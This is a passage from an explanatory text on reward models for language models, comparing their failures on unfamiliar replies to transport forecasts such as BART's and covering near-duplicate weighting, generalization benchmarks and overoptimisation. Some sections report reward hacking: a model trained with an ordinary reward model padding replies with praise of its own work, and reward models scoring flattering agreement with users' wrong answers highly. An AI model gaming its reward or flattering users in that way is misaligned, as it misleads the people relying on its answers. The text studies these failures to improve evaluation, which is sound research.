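Procaccia and colleagues define a requirement called robustness to approximate clones. For any set of replies and any small tolerance $\delta$, there must be some distance $\epsilon$ such that, when a new reply is added within $\epsilon$ of an existing one, the two get scores within $\delta$ of each other and no existing reply's score moves by more than $\delta$. The requirement applies when there are enough comparisons to know how often each reply beats each of the others. With fewer comparisons, data on a near-duplicate could still be informative, and the scores should respond to them.

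The example shows that the standard method fails this test. Removing exact copies from the data would fix the example but not the general problem, because language models often write near-copies of a reply and rarely write exact ones.

Their solution is to give each reply a weight according to how much of the space of possible replies it represents. A reply's weight is the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other reply in the data. In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and there are replies at three of its corners:

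| Reply | Weight with three replies | Weight with four replies |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The fourth reply is a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1) and takes over most of its weight. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone, so the other two replies lose little. The closer the near-duplicate is to the original, the less they lose.

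Training then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both replies. The program looks for the scores $s$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{x,\,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_x - s_y)}} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,s_x^2$$

where $w(x)$ is the weight of reply $x$ and $p(x \succ y)$ is how often raters prefer $x$ to $y$. The last term stops the scores from growing without limit (its $\lambda$ is a separate setting from the one in the language model's training objective). Replies now rank by their weighted average win rate. If the two descriptions about food share the third of the weight that one of them had before, the averages go back to 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and romance is first again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method meets their requirement as long as each rater's own scores change only gradually with distance.

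In the experiment, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions of Paris and simulated the three groups of raters. One dataset had descriptions about romance, art and food, and the other also had descriptions about restaurants that nearly duplicated the ones about food. Each dataset contained 1,000 comparisons. An ordinary reward model gave its highest average score to romance when trained on the first dataset and to art when trained on the second. With the weights, the average scores were roughly the same for both datasets. The researchers chose the tastes and topics to bring out the problem, and they say the result does not show how common it is.

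The protection depends on the measure of distance. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces detecting duplicates with specifying when two replies count as close. Two medical replies that differ only in a decimal point may be close together in an embedding, but raters who notice the error will score them very differently, so the assumption behind the proof fails. The method would still treat the replies as near-duplicates and divide one region's weight between them.

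The modeller also has to define the space of possible replies. The experiment used a cube in a high-dimensional embedding, and most points in such a cube probably correspond to no text that anyone would write. Yet the size of the empty region around a reply determines its weight. In the square, the reply at (0, 0) gets about a third of the total because it has no close neighbours. A single bizarre reply could likewise get a large weight, and a few careless judgements about it would affect the other scores more than they do in ordinary training.

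The proof also assumes many comparisons between every pair of replies. In practice, a language model often writes new replies for each query, so each reply appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar replies and treating each group as one option. This would give more comparisons per option, but the modeller would have to decide which replies belong together, much as a transport planner decides which options share a nest.

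That decision is still necessary even if we give up scores altogether. Halpern and colleagues describe a voting method called a maximal lottery, which chooses a random mixture of replies that no other mixture beats on average. Adding an exact copy of a reply does not change the mixture, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original, because even a tiny preference between the two can decide which one the mixture includes.

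## Checking a forecast against a real new option: San Francisco's BART railway

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was about to get an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Commuters there travelled mainly by car and bus, so the opening would test whether a model fitted to car and bus trips could predict how many people would take the train.

McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that transport planners then relied on gravity models, which predict the number of trips between two zones from the size of the zones and the travel time between them. These models are little use for forecasting demand for a kind of transport that does not exist yet. McFadden proposed modeling each person's choice instead, using details such as the number of blocks to the bus stop and the length of the wait.

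His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and again, on a larger scale, in 1973. The team used logit models of the commuters' choices to forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. In 1975, with the trains running, they interviewed the same people again and found that the true figure was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%. BART had also forecast a total ridership of 258,500 in 1975, but the actual figure was 131,400, as Melvin Webber noted in ACCESS Magazine in 2002.

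The forecast became a famous success. David Henderson's short biography of McFadden for Econlib gives the 6.3% and the 6.2% without qualification. McFadden himself is more careful and writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and predicted too many bus passengers.

### A less flattering account

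Kenneth Train, who worked on the same project, published a more detailed check, *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). It describes a logit model fitted to the choices of 771 workers before BART was available to them. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The model had weights for cost, travel time, walking, waiting and several facts about the household, such as how many cars it had.

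Train then applied the model to a sample of workers from after the opening. They had three more options, because they could reach a BART station on foot, by bus or by car. The first two columns of figures show the result:

| | Predicted | Actual | Predicted without BART on foot | Actual without BART on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
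| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The model predicted that 12.3% of these workers would ride BART, but 6.8% did. Almost all of the error came from riders who walked to the station, because the model predicted twelve times as many of them as there were.

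The last two columns show how the same project could also report a near-perfect forecast. To see how the model did apart from its worst mistake, Train removed BART on foot from everyone's options and dropped the four people who had chosen it. BART's predicted share was then 6.3% and its actual share 6.2%. The shares McFadden gives for driving alone, sharing a car and taking the bus also match this version to the decimal. His figures therefore seem to come from this version, although his article doesn't mention the exclusion.

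Leaving out an option is a reasonable way to find out where a model went wrong, but nobody could have known before BART opened which option to leave out. A planner using this model would have forecast a 12.3% share for BART, closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the actual share.

The close match between 6.3% and 6.2% is also partly luck. If four people were 0.6% of the sample, it contained about 635 workers, and only about 39 of them reached BART by bus or car. With so few riders, chance could easily have moved the actual share up or down by a percentage point. But the gap between 12.3% and 6.8% is much too large to be due to chance.

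### The resemblance hidden in the forecast

In a choice model, the bus's constant represents whatever the listed attributes miss, such as seat comfort, fear of crime and the embarrassment of fumbling for change. Train could calculate BART's travel times and costs, but he had to use the bus's constants for BART. He gave BART reached by car the constant for a bus reached by car, and he gave the other two ways of using BART the constant for a bus reached on foot.

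So the forecast depended on a judgement of similarity, even though the method was supposed to work from attributes alone. It was also a judgement that could reasonably have gone another way. Train considered treating all three ways of using BART like a bus reached on foot, and the fitted weights show how much this would have mattered. Take a household with two drivers and two cars. Before any times and costs come in, a bus reached by car scores

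$$-5.49 + 2 \times 0.99 + 2.33 = -1.18$$

relative to a bus reached on foot. The first number is the constant, the second term is for the two drivers, and the last is for having a car for each of them. Under the other assumption, BART reached by car would have scored 1.18 higher for this household, which would have more than tripled its share relative to every other option. The choices made before BART opened fit both assumptions equally well.

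The error for BART on foot was even larger. If all commuters were alike, its score would have to fall by about 2.6 to bring its share from 7.5% to 0.6%. Under the model's weights, 37 extra minutes of walking a day would lower the score by the same amount.

The planners of the imaginary railway in the earlier examples made the same assumption without stating it. They gave the railway a score of 1 based only on its time and cost, as if its other qualities were no better or worse than the bus's, and forecast a share of 20%. An error as large as BART's would reduce that share to about 2%. An unlisted advantage worth 0.5 would raise it from 20% to 29%. Publishing the forecast for several plausible constants would be more honest than publishing a single number, even if the range is uncomfortably wide.

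### Looking for the cause

An obvious possible cause of the error was independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which makes a logit model overpredict how many drivers will switch to a new option that resembles existing ones. Trains and buses are similar, and the model predicted 37% too many public transport users overall. Kenneth Train therefore fitted two models without IIA. In both, a commuter first chose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then, if they chose public transport, picked a particular kind. In one model, the value of public transport depended on the commuter's most likely choice within it, and in the other it depended on all the available kinds together.

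They still predicted 35% and 22% too many public transport users. Train concluded that IIA was not the main cause, though it may have contributed. The second model's excess was about two fifths smaller than the first's, but grouping similar options cannot correct a wrong constant, and these models presumably also used the bus's constants for BART.

Next, Train used the choices people made after the opening to test whether they gave four attributes different weights for BART and for the bus. A minute on a comfortable train might bother people less than a minute on a bus, waiting might be easier indoors, and walking might be worse because car parks surrounded many of the stations. He found no significant differences. But when he estimated a separate constant for BART reached on foot, it was significantly lower than the bus's, so something about this option that was not on the list of attributes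 was putting people off.

The constant does not show what that was. McFadden blames an overestimate of people's willingness to walk, but the model already weighted a minute of walking the same as 2.7 minutes on a bus or train, and Train's test found no clear evidence that people disliked walking to BART more than walking to a bus. But only four people in the sample walked to BART, so the test could have missed quite a large difference.

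The data also contained a mistake in the walking times, which a computer program calculated from simulated maps of the transport network. To make the map for 1975, researchers started from a plan for 1980 and deleted the bus lines that did not exist yet, but they did not update the walking times. People therefore appeared to live closer to a bus stop than they did. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the pre-opening data as in the post-opening data, although the bus network had hardly changed. This could explain why the model predicted too many bus passengers. It does not explain the error for BART reached on foot, because planners knew fairly well where the stations would be.

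Train called his conclusions tentative and was preparing to repeat the tests with walking times calculated by hand. If he was right about the main cause, better statistics would not have corrected the forecast, because even 771,000 commuters who had never seen BART would have provided no more information about its constant than the 771 in the sample did.

### Why the old choices can mislead

The walking weight itself may have been wrong for a reason Train did not examine. Brathwaite and Walker (2017), in *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)*, argue that forecasters tend to confuse the behavior of people who already have a short walk or a cheap fare with how people would behave if someone gave them one.

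They illustrate the difference with an imaginary study of cycling. People who choose to cycle to work at least three times a week probably also cycle a lot for fun. If a doctor made a random group cycle to work as often, that group would probably cycle less for fun than the first group, because some of its members dislike cycling.

The same thing could happen with walking to public transport. Suppose people who like buses tend to choose homes near a bus stop. They take the bus often, partly because they like it, and a model that accounts only for their short walk will overestimate the walk's effect. When a railway station opens near people who chose their homes for other reasons, fewer of them will use it than the model predicts. This would produce an error like the one for walking to BART, but there is no evidence on whether it caused that error.

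Testing the model on a random part of the data from before BART would not reveal this problem, because the people in the test set would have chosen their homes in the same way as everyone else and none of them could have taken BART. Train's model predicted 68% of the original commuters' choices correctly, but that was no evidence about BART's constant.

### Asking people about an option that does not exist

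If the old choices contain no information about a new option's constant, a forecaster can run a stated-choice survey, which asks people to choose between familiar options and a description of the new one. McFadden writes that economists have since learned to forecast demand for innovative products much better by asking about carefully structured hypothetical choices.

The planners of the imaginary railway could show commuters a bus that takes 40 minutes and costs 2 dollars, and a train that takes 35 minutes and costs 4 dollars. According to the weights from past choices, the two are equally good, so half the commuters should pick each. If only 30% pick the train, its constant must be lower than the bus's by

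$$\ln \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

and the forecast share falls from about 20% to just under 10%.

The planners can also vary one attribute at a time. They might describe the same train with a two-minute walk to the station and then with a twelve-minute walk, keeping the bus stop as far away as the station each time. If the train does equally badly against the bus at both distances, the walk is not the reason. If it does much worse at twelve minutes, people mind walking to a train more than walking to a bus. A few hundred survey answers might have settled this question for BART, where four real passengers were too few.

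The main weakness of the survey is that people don't have to act on their answers. They may choose the train because they approve of railways, then drive to work as usual. They also answer before they have used the train. Someone who has never walked through a station car park on a wet evening may not consider that walk, and if the survey doesn't mention it, the estimated constant will leave out its effect.

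The survey's wording also matters. McFadden notes that context easily sways how people perceive unfamiliar options, and that drivers notice parking charges more than the falling value of their cars. A survey that prints the full cost of driving beside the train fare would draw attention to a cost people usually overlook, and would probably overestimate how many people will take the train. McFadden gives no figures for how much better the surveys forecast, so his claim that they do is an expert's judgement rather than a test result. Forecasters can reduce the effect of wording by using the survey to learn how the new option compares with familiar ones, and using real choices to estimate how people weigh time and money.

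### Later forecasts

Economists have rarely repeated the BART test. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2018) say that, to their knowledge, they are the first since BART to publish a choice model's predictions before a reform and then compare them with the outcome. Publishing the predictions first matters because a researcher who already knows the result can try several models and report the one that fits, perhaps without meaning to.

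Pathak and Shi studied a change in how Boston assigned children to public schools. Each family ranks schools from a list of those it may apply to, and in 2014 the city changed the lists. For a typical child entering at the younger of the two main grades, the change removed sixteen options, added three and kept nine. Pathak and Shi used families' earlier rankings to predict both the new rankings and results such as how far children would travel. For comparison, they also made predictions using the simple rule that families prefer schools with better test results and, among similar schools, the nearest.

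The choice models beat the simple rule in only one of the two grades. Most of their errors came from wrong guesses about who would apply. When Pathak and Shi used the actual applicants instead, the choice models did better than the rule, and refitting them to the new rankings hardly improved them. Families' preferences seem to have stayed much the same when their options changed.

This is encouraging, but the schools, unlike BART, were already familiar. Other families had been ranking them for years, so the researchers did not have to guess how people would feel about an unknown kind of school. Train did not have to guess who the commuters would be, because he used a sample from after the opening. A planner forecasting a real railway has to guess both who the commuters will be and how they will feel about it.

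Railway forecasts in general have a poor record. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) reports a study of 27 rail projects in which forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 106% on average. *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 164 large public transport projects in the United States. Ridership was 24.6% below the forecast on average, and about 70% of the forecasts were too high. The average shortfall was about 52% for forecasts made before 2000 and 22% for later ones.

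The difficulty of extending preferences does not explain all of these errors. Hoque and colleagues partly blame the recent ones on ride-hailing services, which drew passengers away after 2012. Money also played a part, because cities that wanted a railway had a reason to be optimistic. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes how the US government at first ranked projects by their forecast ridership relative to cost, and links the later improvement to forecasts mattering less.

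Even if every forecaster were honest, the project with the highest forecast would tend to fall short of it. Suppose ten proposed railways would cost the same and each attract 50,000 passengers a day, but the forecasts vary by chance from 30,000 to 80,000. A government that funds the railway with the highest forecast will get 30,000 fewer passengers a day than it expected. A best-of-N program has the same problem when it picks the reply with the highest score.

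The verdict also depends on when the forecast is checked. ACCESS Magazine reported that by 2002 BART was carrying about 313,000 trips each weekday, more than its planners had expected for 1975. Webber attributed the growth to a larger population, new routes, worse traffic and the maturing of the system. The higher figure therefore doesn't prove that people had come to like the railway more.

A forecast can also get the total number of passengers about right but be wrong about where they come from. London's Elizabeth line, which opened its central section in May 2022, carried 155.2 million journeys in its first year. Transport for London's *Travel in London 2023* (2023) describes this as broadly in line with the latest forecast. But according to TransportXtra's *Elizabeth Line data analysis reveals major unexpected modal shifts*, planners had expected only 2% of the line's demand to come from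 new journeys and people switching from outside public transport, while the estimate for January 2023 was 30%.

By September 2023, Transport for London put the share at 37.8%, but that included former bus passengers and people who had returned to public transport sooner after the pandemic because of the new line, so truly new travel may be much lower. Huseyin (2025), in *Transport use in capital driven up by Elizabeth line's popularity*, reports a later evaluation that found 71,000 additional trips on London's transport network each weekday, about a tenth of the line's daily journeys in autumn 2023. Even so, a much smaller proportion of the line's passengers came from other rail services than planners had forecast. A rail operator that used the forecast to plan its own timetable could have cut trains that people still needed.

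## Testing reward models on unfamiliar responses

Developers can check a reward model's predictions about unfamiliar replies within days, whereas a transport planner may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right. The check is quick because a language model can write almost any kind of reply on request, and people can then judge it. How much developers learn depends on which replies they test.

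### Holding out a whole kind

Most tests of a reward model use a random sample of comparisons from the same source as its training data, so a good result is little evidence of how well the model will judge new kinds of reply. Similarly, testing a travel model on the choices commuters made before BART opened would be little evidence of how well it could predict BART ridership.

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 9,000 of 10,000 comparisons and tests it on the other 1,000, chosen at random. Raters always prefer the more accurate reply, and in 95% of the comparisons it is also the longer one. A reward model that has learned to score only length will match the raters' choices in about 95% of the test comparisons. It will get the other 50 or so wrong, because in those the more accurate reply is shorter, and the developer could easily mistake these errors for noise in the ratings.

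A better test holds out a whole kind of reply. The developer removes from the training data every comparison that the shorter reply won, then tests the model on those comparisons. A model that scores replies by accuracy will still do well, while one that scores them by length will get 0%. The developer can also hold out a kind of prompt, by training on cooking and history and testing on code, or a kind of preference, by training on ratings from people who like detail and testing on requests for a brief answer.

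The developer still has to guess which kinds of response matter, and any kind they can hold out of training is only a stand-in for the responses nobody has thought of. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compares such tests to wind tunnels, which let engineers check parts of an aircraft before it flies.

### Early tests

Clymer and colleagues built 69 of these tests. In each, they trained a reward model on up to 650 examples of one kind and tested it on pairs of another kind, where guessing would be right half the time. Their main model was Meta's LLaMA-30B, so the exact figures are dated, but the overall pattern is still useful.

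The model often did well when the subject changed. After training on Python programming, it picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. It seemed to have learned to recognise whether a reply follows the prompt's instructions. To check, the researchers designed tests in which following the instructions meant doing something unusual. One prompt is a request to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, along with a statement that an answer in capitals would earn $100.

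| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Obeying despite a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Code | Giving a wrong answer on request | 42% | 95% |
| Code | Questions about common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions that invite a typical human error | 13% | 100% |

The last column shows that the model could tell the replies apart, but it had learned from its training examples to pick up on something else, related to how ordinary a reply was. The reward model agreed with a simple rule, which picks whichever reply the original language model assigns a higher probability, more often (70% of the time) than it chose the correct reply (66%).

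Clymer and colleagues are unsure why. If the model had learned the rule from its training examples, it should have followed the rule more closely when the rule worked well on those examples, but the two were only weakly related. They suggest that features common in internet text may be easier for a model to learn.

They kept 15 of the hardest and most varied tests as a benchmark called GENIES. They scored each method by how much it improved on the simple rule, as a percentage of the accuracy the model could reach when trained on the kind being tested. An improvement of about 48% was possible. Ordinary training achieved 4%, and the best of the seven methods they tried achieved 12%.

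In most of the cases examined, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the kind being tested completely changed the result. Length was the exception. A model trained on pairs in which the better reply was shorter kept choosing short replies even when 10% of its examples favored longer ones. A developer who can foresee a new kind of reply should therefore collect some feedback on it, but a handful of examples may not be enough.

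In the GENIES tests, the prompts and the replies usually changed together. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed them separately. They used a small reward model that had learned from English summaries, and translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Guessing again gives 50%. The last column shows the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy:

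| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Unfamiliar replies harmed the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. One likely reason is that both replies in a pair share the same prompt, so an error caused by the prompt can cancel out. A more worrying possibility is that the model made little use of the prompt. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the words of the text to be summarized with random ones, accuracy fell less than they expected, even though judging a summary properly requires the text.

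They also scrambled the summaries to different degrees. With light scrambling, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, and its confidence fell as far as its accuracy only with heavy scrambling. The model was most overconfident about slightly strange replies. These results come from one small model, and translation software may have damaged some of the summaries, so the exact figures matter less than the difference in results between prompts and replies.

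### Two newer benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models mostly on new prompts. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six subject areas, the model must pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and tests whether a model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

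An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family had the highest average in their results, 84.1%. Fein and colleagues found that it still led the benchmark's public ranking in 2026. It scored only 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The benchmark's prompts are new, but most are familiar kinds of request, so the average doesn't measure how well the model would do on a strange one.

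Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 replies on other tasks, and the results had a 0.87 correlation with benchmark scores. That is a clear improvement on the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, scores on the original had come to correlate negatively with the quality of the language models trained using them.

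The new benchmark predicted results much less well when the researchers used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. Most of the reasonably good ones produced about equally good language models. But results dropped sharply when the reward model had a different starting point from the language model or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

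In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) vary which reply is preferred. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four replies in different styles, from casual to formal and from terse to wordy. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each reply. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. All four replies are meant to be acceptable, so the reward model must use the prompt to judge which fits best.

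A reward model that ignored the prompt would give the four replies the same ranking every time. It would be right for one of the four prompts and wrong for the other three, which is exactly the 25% expected from guessing. The best of 24 reward models reached 49.27%. This was a large general language model, Qwen3-235B, which the researchers asked to rank the replies. The best purpose-built reward model was almost as accurate and much more consistent when they reworded the prompt:

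| | Correct in pairs | Correct among four | Same ranking for three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing correctly | 50% | 25% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

The Skywork model in this table averaged 78.4% on RewardBench 2, so it did far worse at matching good replies to different wishes than at telling good replies from bad ones. The table also shows why pairwise accuracy can mislead a developer who wants to use best-of-N. To pick the right reply from four, a model has to get three comparisons right. If these comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy in pairs would mean only 34% among four, and picking from hundreds of candidates would be harder still.

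The largest models in the test date from 2025, so the 49% is not a limit on what current systems can do. Some of the errors may also be debatable, because users might not always agree that the intended reply is the best one. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality control, and people inspected a fifth of the data.

### Why searching for high scores finds unfamiliar replies

All these benchmarks use a fixed set of replies, but during reinforcement learning a reward model influences which replies it will have to score. Suppose a language model ends one story in 100,000 with a paragraph praising the story, and the reward model mistakenly adds 3 points for this. The raters' 10,000 comparisons contain 20,000 replies, so they probably include no such story, and a random test won't either. But when the language model writes one during reinforcement learning, the high score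 makes similar endings more likely. Those endings also score highly, so they can become common.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports a similar problem in training language models to write fiction and other texts. After training with an ordinary reward model, one language model added long explanations and praise of its own work. These additions made up about 22% of its average reply length, compared with about 4% for a language model trained with a different kind of reward model.

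Best-of-N also finds rare replies if N is large. And even if the reward model's errors were pure chance, the reply with the highest score would tend to be one with a lucky error, like the railway with the highest forecast. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. If a score is the reply's worth plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves, then a reply that scores $\hat{x}$ above the average has an expected worth above the average of

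$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\text{variance of worth}}{\text{variance of worth} + \text{variance of error}}$$

When true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, a reply that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. A higher score still means a better reply. Searching harder for high-scoring replies makes them worse only if the errors grow as the replies become less familiar. For example, the reward model may keep adding points for length long after extra length has stopped helping.

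### How far a search can go

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically. Asking people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, the "gold model", instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then searched for replies that a small model scored highly and scored those replies with the gold model.

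At first both scores rose. After a while the small model's score kept rising but the gold score fell, which is called overoptimisation. The gold score followed a simple curve for each way of searching:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the search has moved from the language model's usual replies. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. $\alpha$ describes how quickly the search improves the replies at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly errors offset that improvement.

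With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the best-of-N curve, picking the best of 16 replies gives $d = 1.35$ and improves the gold score by 0.99. The improvement peaks at 1.25 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 replies. Sampling 60,000 replies uses more computing power but reduces the improvement to 1.16.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. A larger language model started with better replies and gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

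*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline with these methods, so training also exploited other features.

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the average improvement in worth can be no greater than

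$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the replies' worth, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all replies that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of that many draws from a bell curve is only so far above the average. If $p$ is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of up to 3.3 standard deviations, and a million comparisons raise this only to 4.5.

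The formula also suggests how hard to search, since more searching cannot raise the limit once $K$ reaches $\ln(1 + 2pM)$. For best-of-N, the number of replies can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward models, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and one based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. These fits are too close to settle the exact form, but the returns to more data clearly diminish fast, since a straight line explained only 57%.

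The good fit is a little surprising, because the theory assumes that a comparison contains no information about replies outside it. The reward models in the experiment scored replies to 128 prompts absent from their training data, so they must have generalized from that data. The curve may therefore be right for a different reason than the one in the proof.

All these studies use a model as the judge. If the gold model and the smaller one share an error, the search can exploit it and the gold score will still go up. The measured decline therefore shows only the part of the problem that the gold model can detect. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses a judge trained on votes on Reddit stories, states that its results do not establish how good the stories are for people.

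### Overrating replies with rewarded features

When a reward model picks the wrong reply from a pair, a tester cannot tell from the error alone whether the model overrated the bad reply or underrated the good one. The tester can find out by changing only one feature of a reply.

Fein and colleagues did this with expressions of doubt, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to factual and reasoning questions. When an answer is wrong, the version that admits doubt should score higher because it misleads people less. All five reward models tended to score the confident wrong answer higher. When the phrase was added only to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

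They tested for flattery by selecting questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then adding to the prompt a wrong answer suggested by the user. Depending on the model, the user's wrong answer then scored highest between 24% and 63% of the time. Ignorance cannot explain this, since the model had ranked the same answers correctly without the suggestion. A reply that warmly agrees with a user's new and unusual mistake could get a high score in the same way.

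These tests require a question with a known answer and a feature that someone has thought of. To find features that nobody has thought of, a tester can search many replies for the ones the reward model scores highest and have people read them. For example, the tester might use the model to pick the best of 4, 64 and 1,024 replies to each prompt, then ask people to compare the winners without seeing the scores. If the scores keep rising but people stop preferring the new winners, the search has gone too far. Reading the winners from the largest search should then reveal a shared feature, such as a paragraph of self-praise.

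### Underrating unusual replies

The opposite error is to give a good reply a low score because it is unusual. This error can begin with the raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to favour replies to which a language model assigns higher probability, even when the replies are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would have the same bias.

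Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. Suppose raters' scores include a bonus of 0.1 times the natural logarithm of a reply's probability. If one joke is 100 times as probable as another and equally funny, its bonus is 0.46 points larger, and raters will choose it 61% of the time. As described earlier, training ideally multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the bonus squares each joke's probability, so the more probable joke becomes 10,000 times as probable as the other.

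Zhang and colleagues proposed a way around this called Verbalized Sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a language model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one from the list. The method can restore variety, but a biased reward model would still give the unusual jokes low scores.

It is less clear how general the bias is. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found, in 450 comparisons between texts by popular language models, that people were slightly more likely to choose the more novel text, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Readers may want originality in a story but not in a tax guide. If so, a reward model trained mainly on practical questions would misjudge stories, even with accurate ratings on those questions.

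Evidence from creative writing fits this explanation but does not prove it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested existing reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts that were equally long and free of factual and grammatical errors, so the texts in each pair differed only in qualities such as originality and style. Standard reward models did little better than guessing. Models that wrote out their reasoning before judging reached 81.8% accuracy. The accuracy of both types varied widely across genres.

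Training a reward model on stories helps it judge some stories more than others. In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on Reddit users' votes beat a general language model that was right 73% of the time. On pairs of newly generated stories, the trained models' choices differed from people's 40% of the time. Some of that disagreement surely reflects taste, since readers also disagree with each other.

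Testing whether a reward model underrates unusual replies requires pairs in which an unusual reply and an ordinary one are equally good. People could carefully rate a large set of replies, and a language model could compute each reply's probability. The tester would then pair replies that have the same rating but very different probabilities. An unbiased reward model should score the unusual reply higher in about half the pairs. If it does so in only 30%, it is underrating unusual replies.

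Reading the highest-scoring replies from a search will not reveal this error, because underrated replies are not among them. The tester has to ask people to rate low-scoring replies too, especially improbable ones. These raters need enough time to appreciate something unfamiliar. If they work as quickly as the original raters, they may share the model's bias, and the test would then not reveal the error.

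## Measuring how uncertain a verdict on a new option is

Nobody can test a reward model on every kind of reply it might have to score, so it would help to know how wrong each score could be. A Gaussian process provides a variance that rises with distance from the data. An ordinary reward model produces only scores, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability for each comparison. That probability isn't enough, because 50% can mean either that the two replies are about equally good or that the model was trained on too few similar replies to tell which is better.

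### Too little data, or people who disagree

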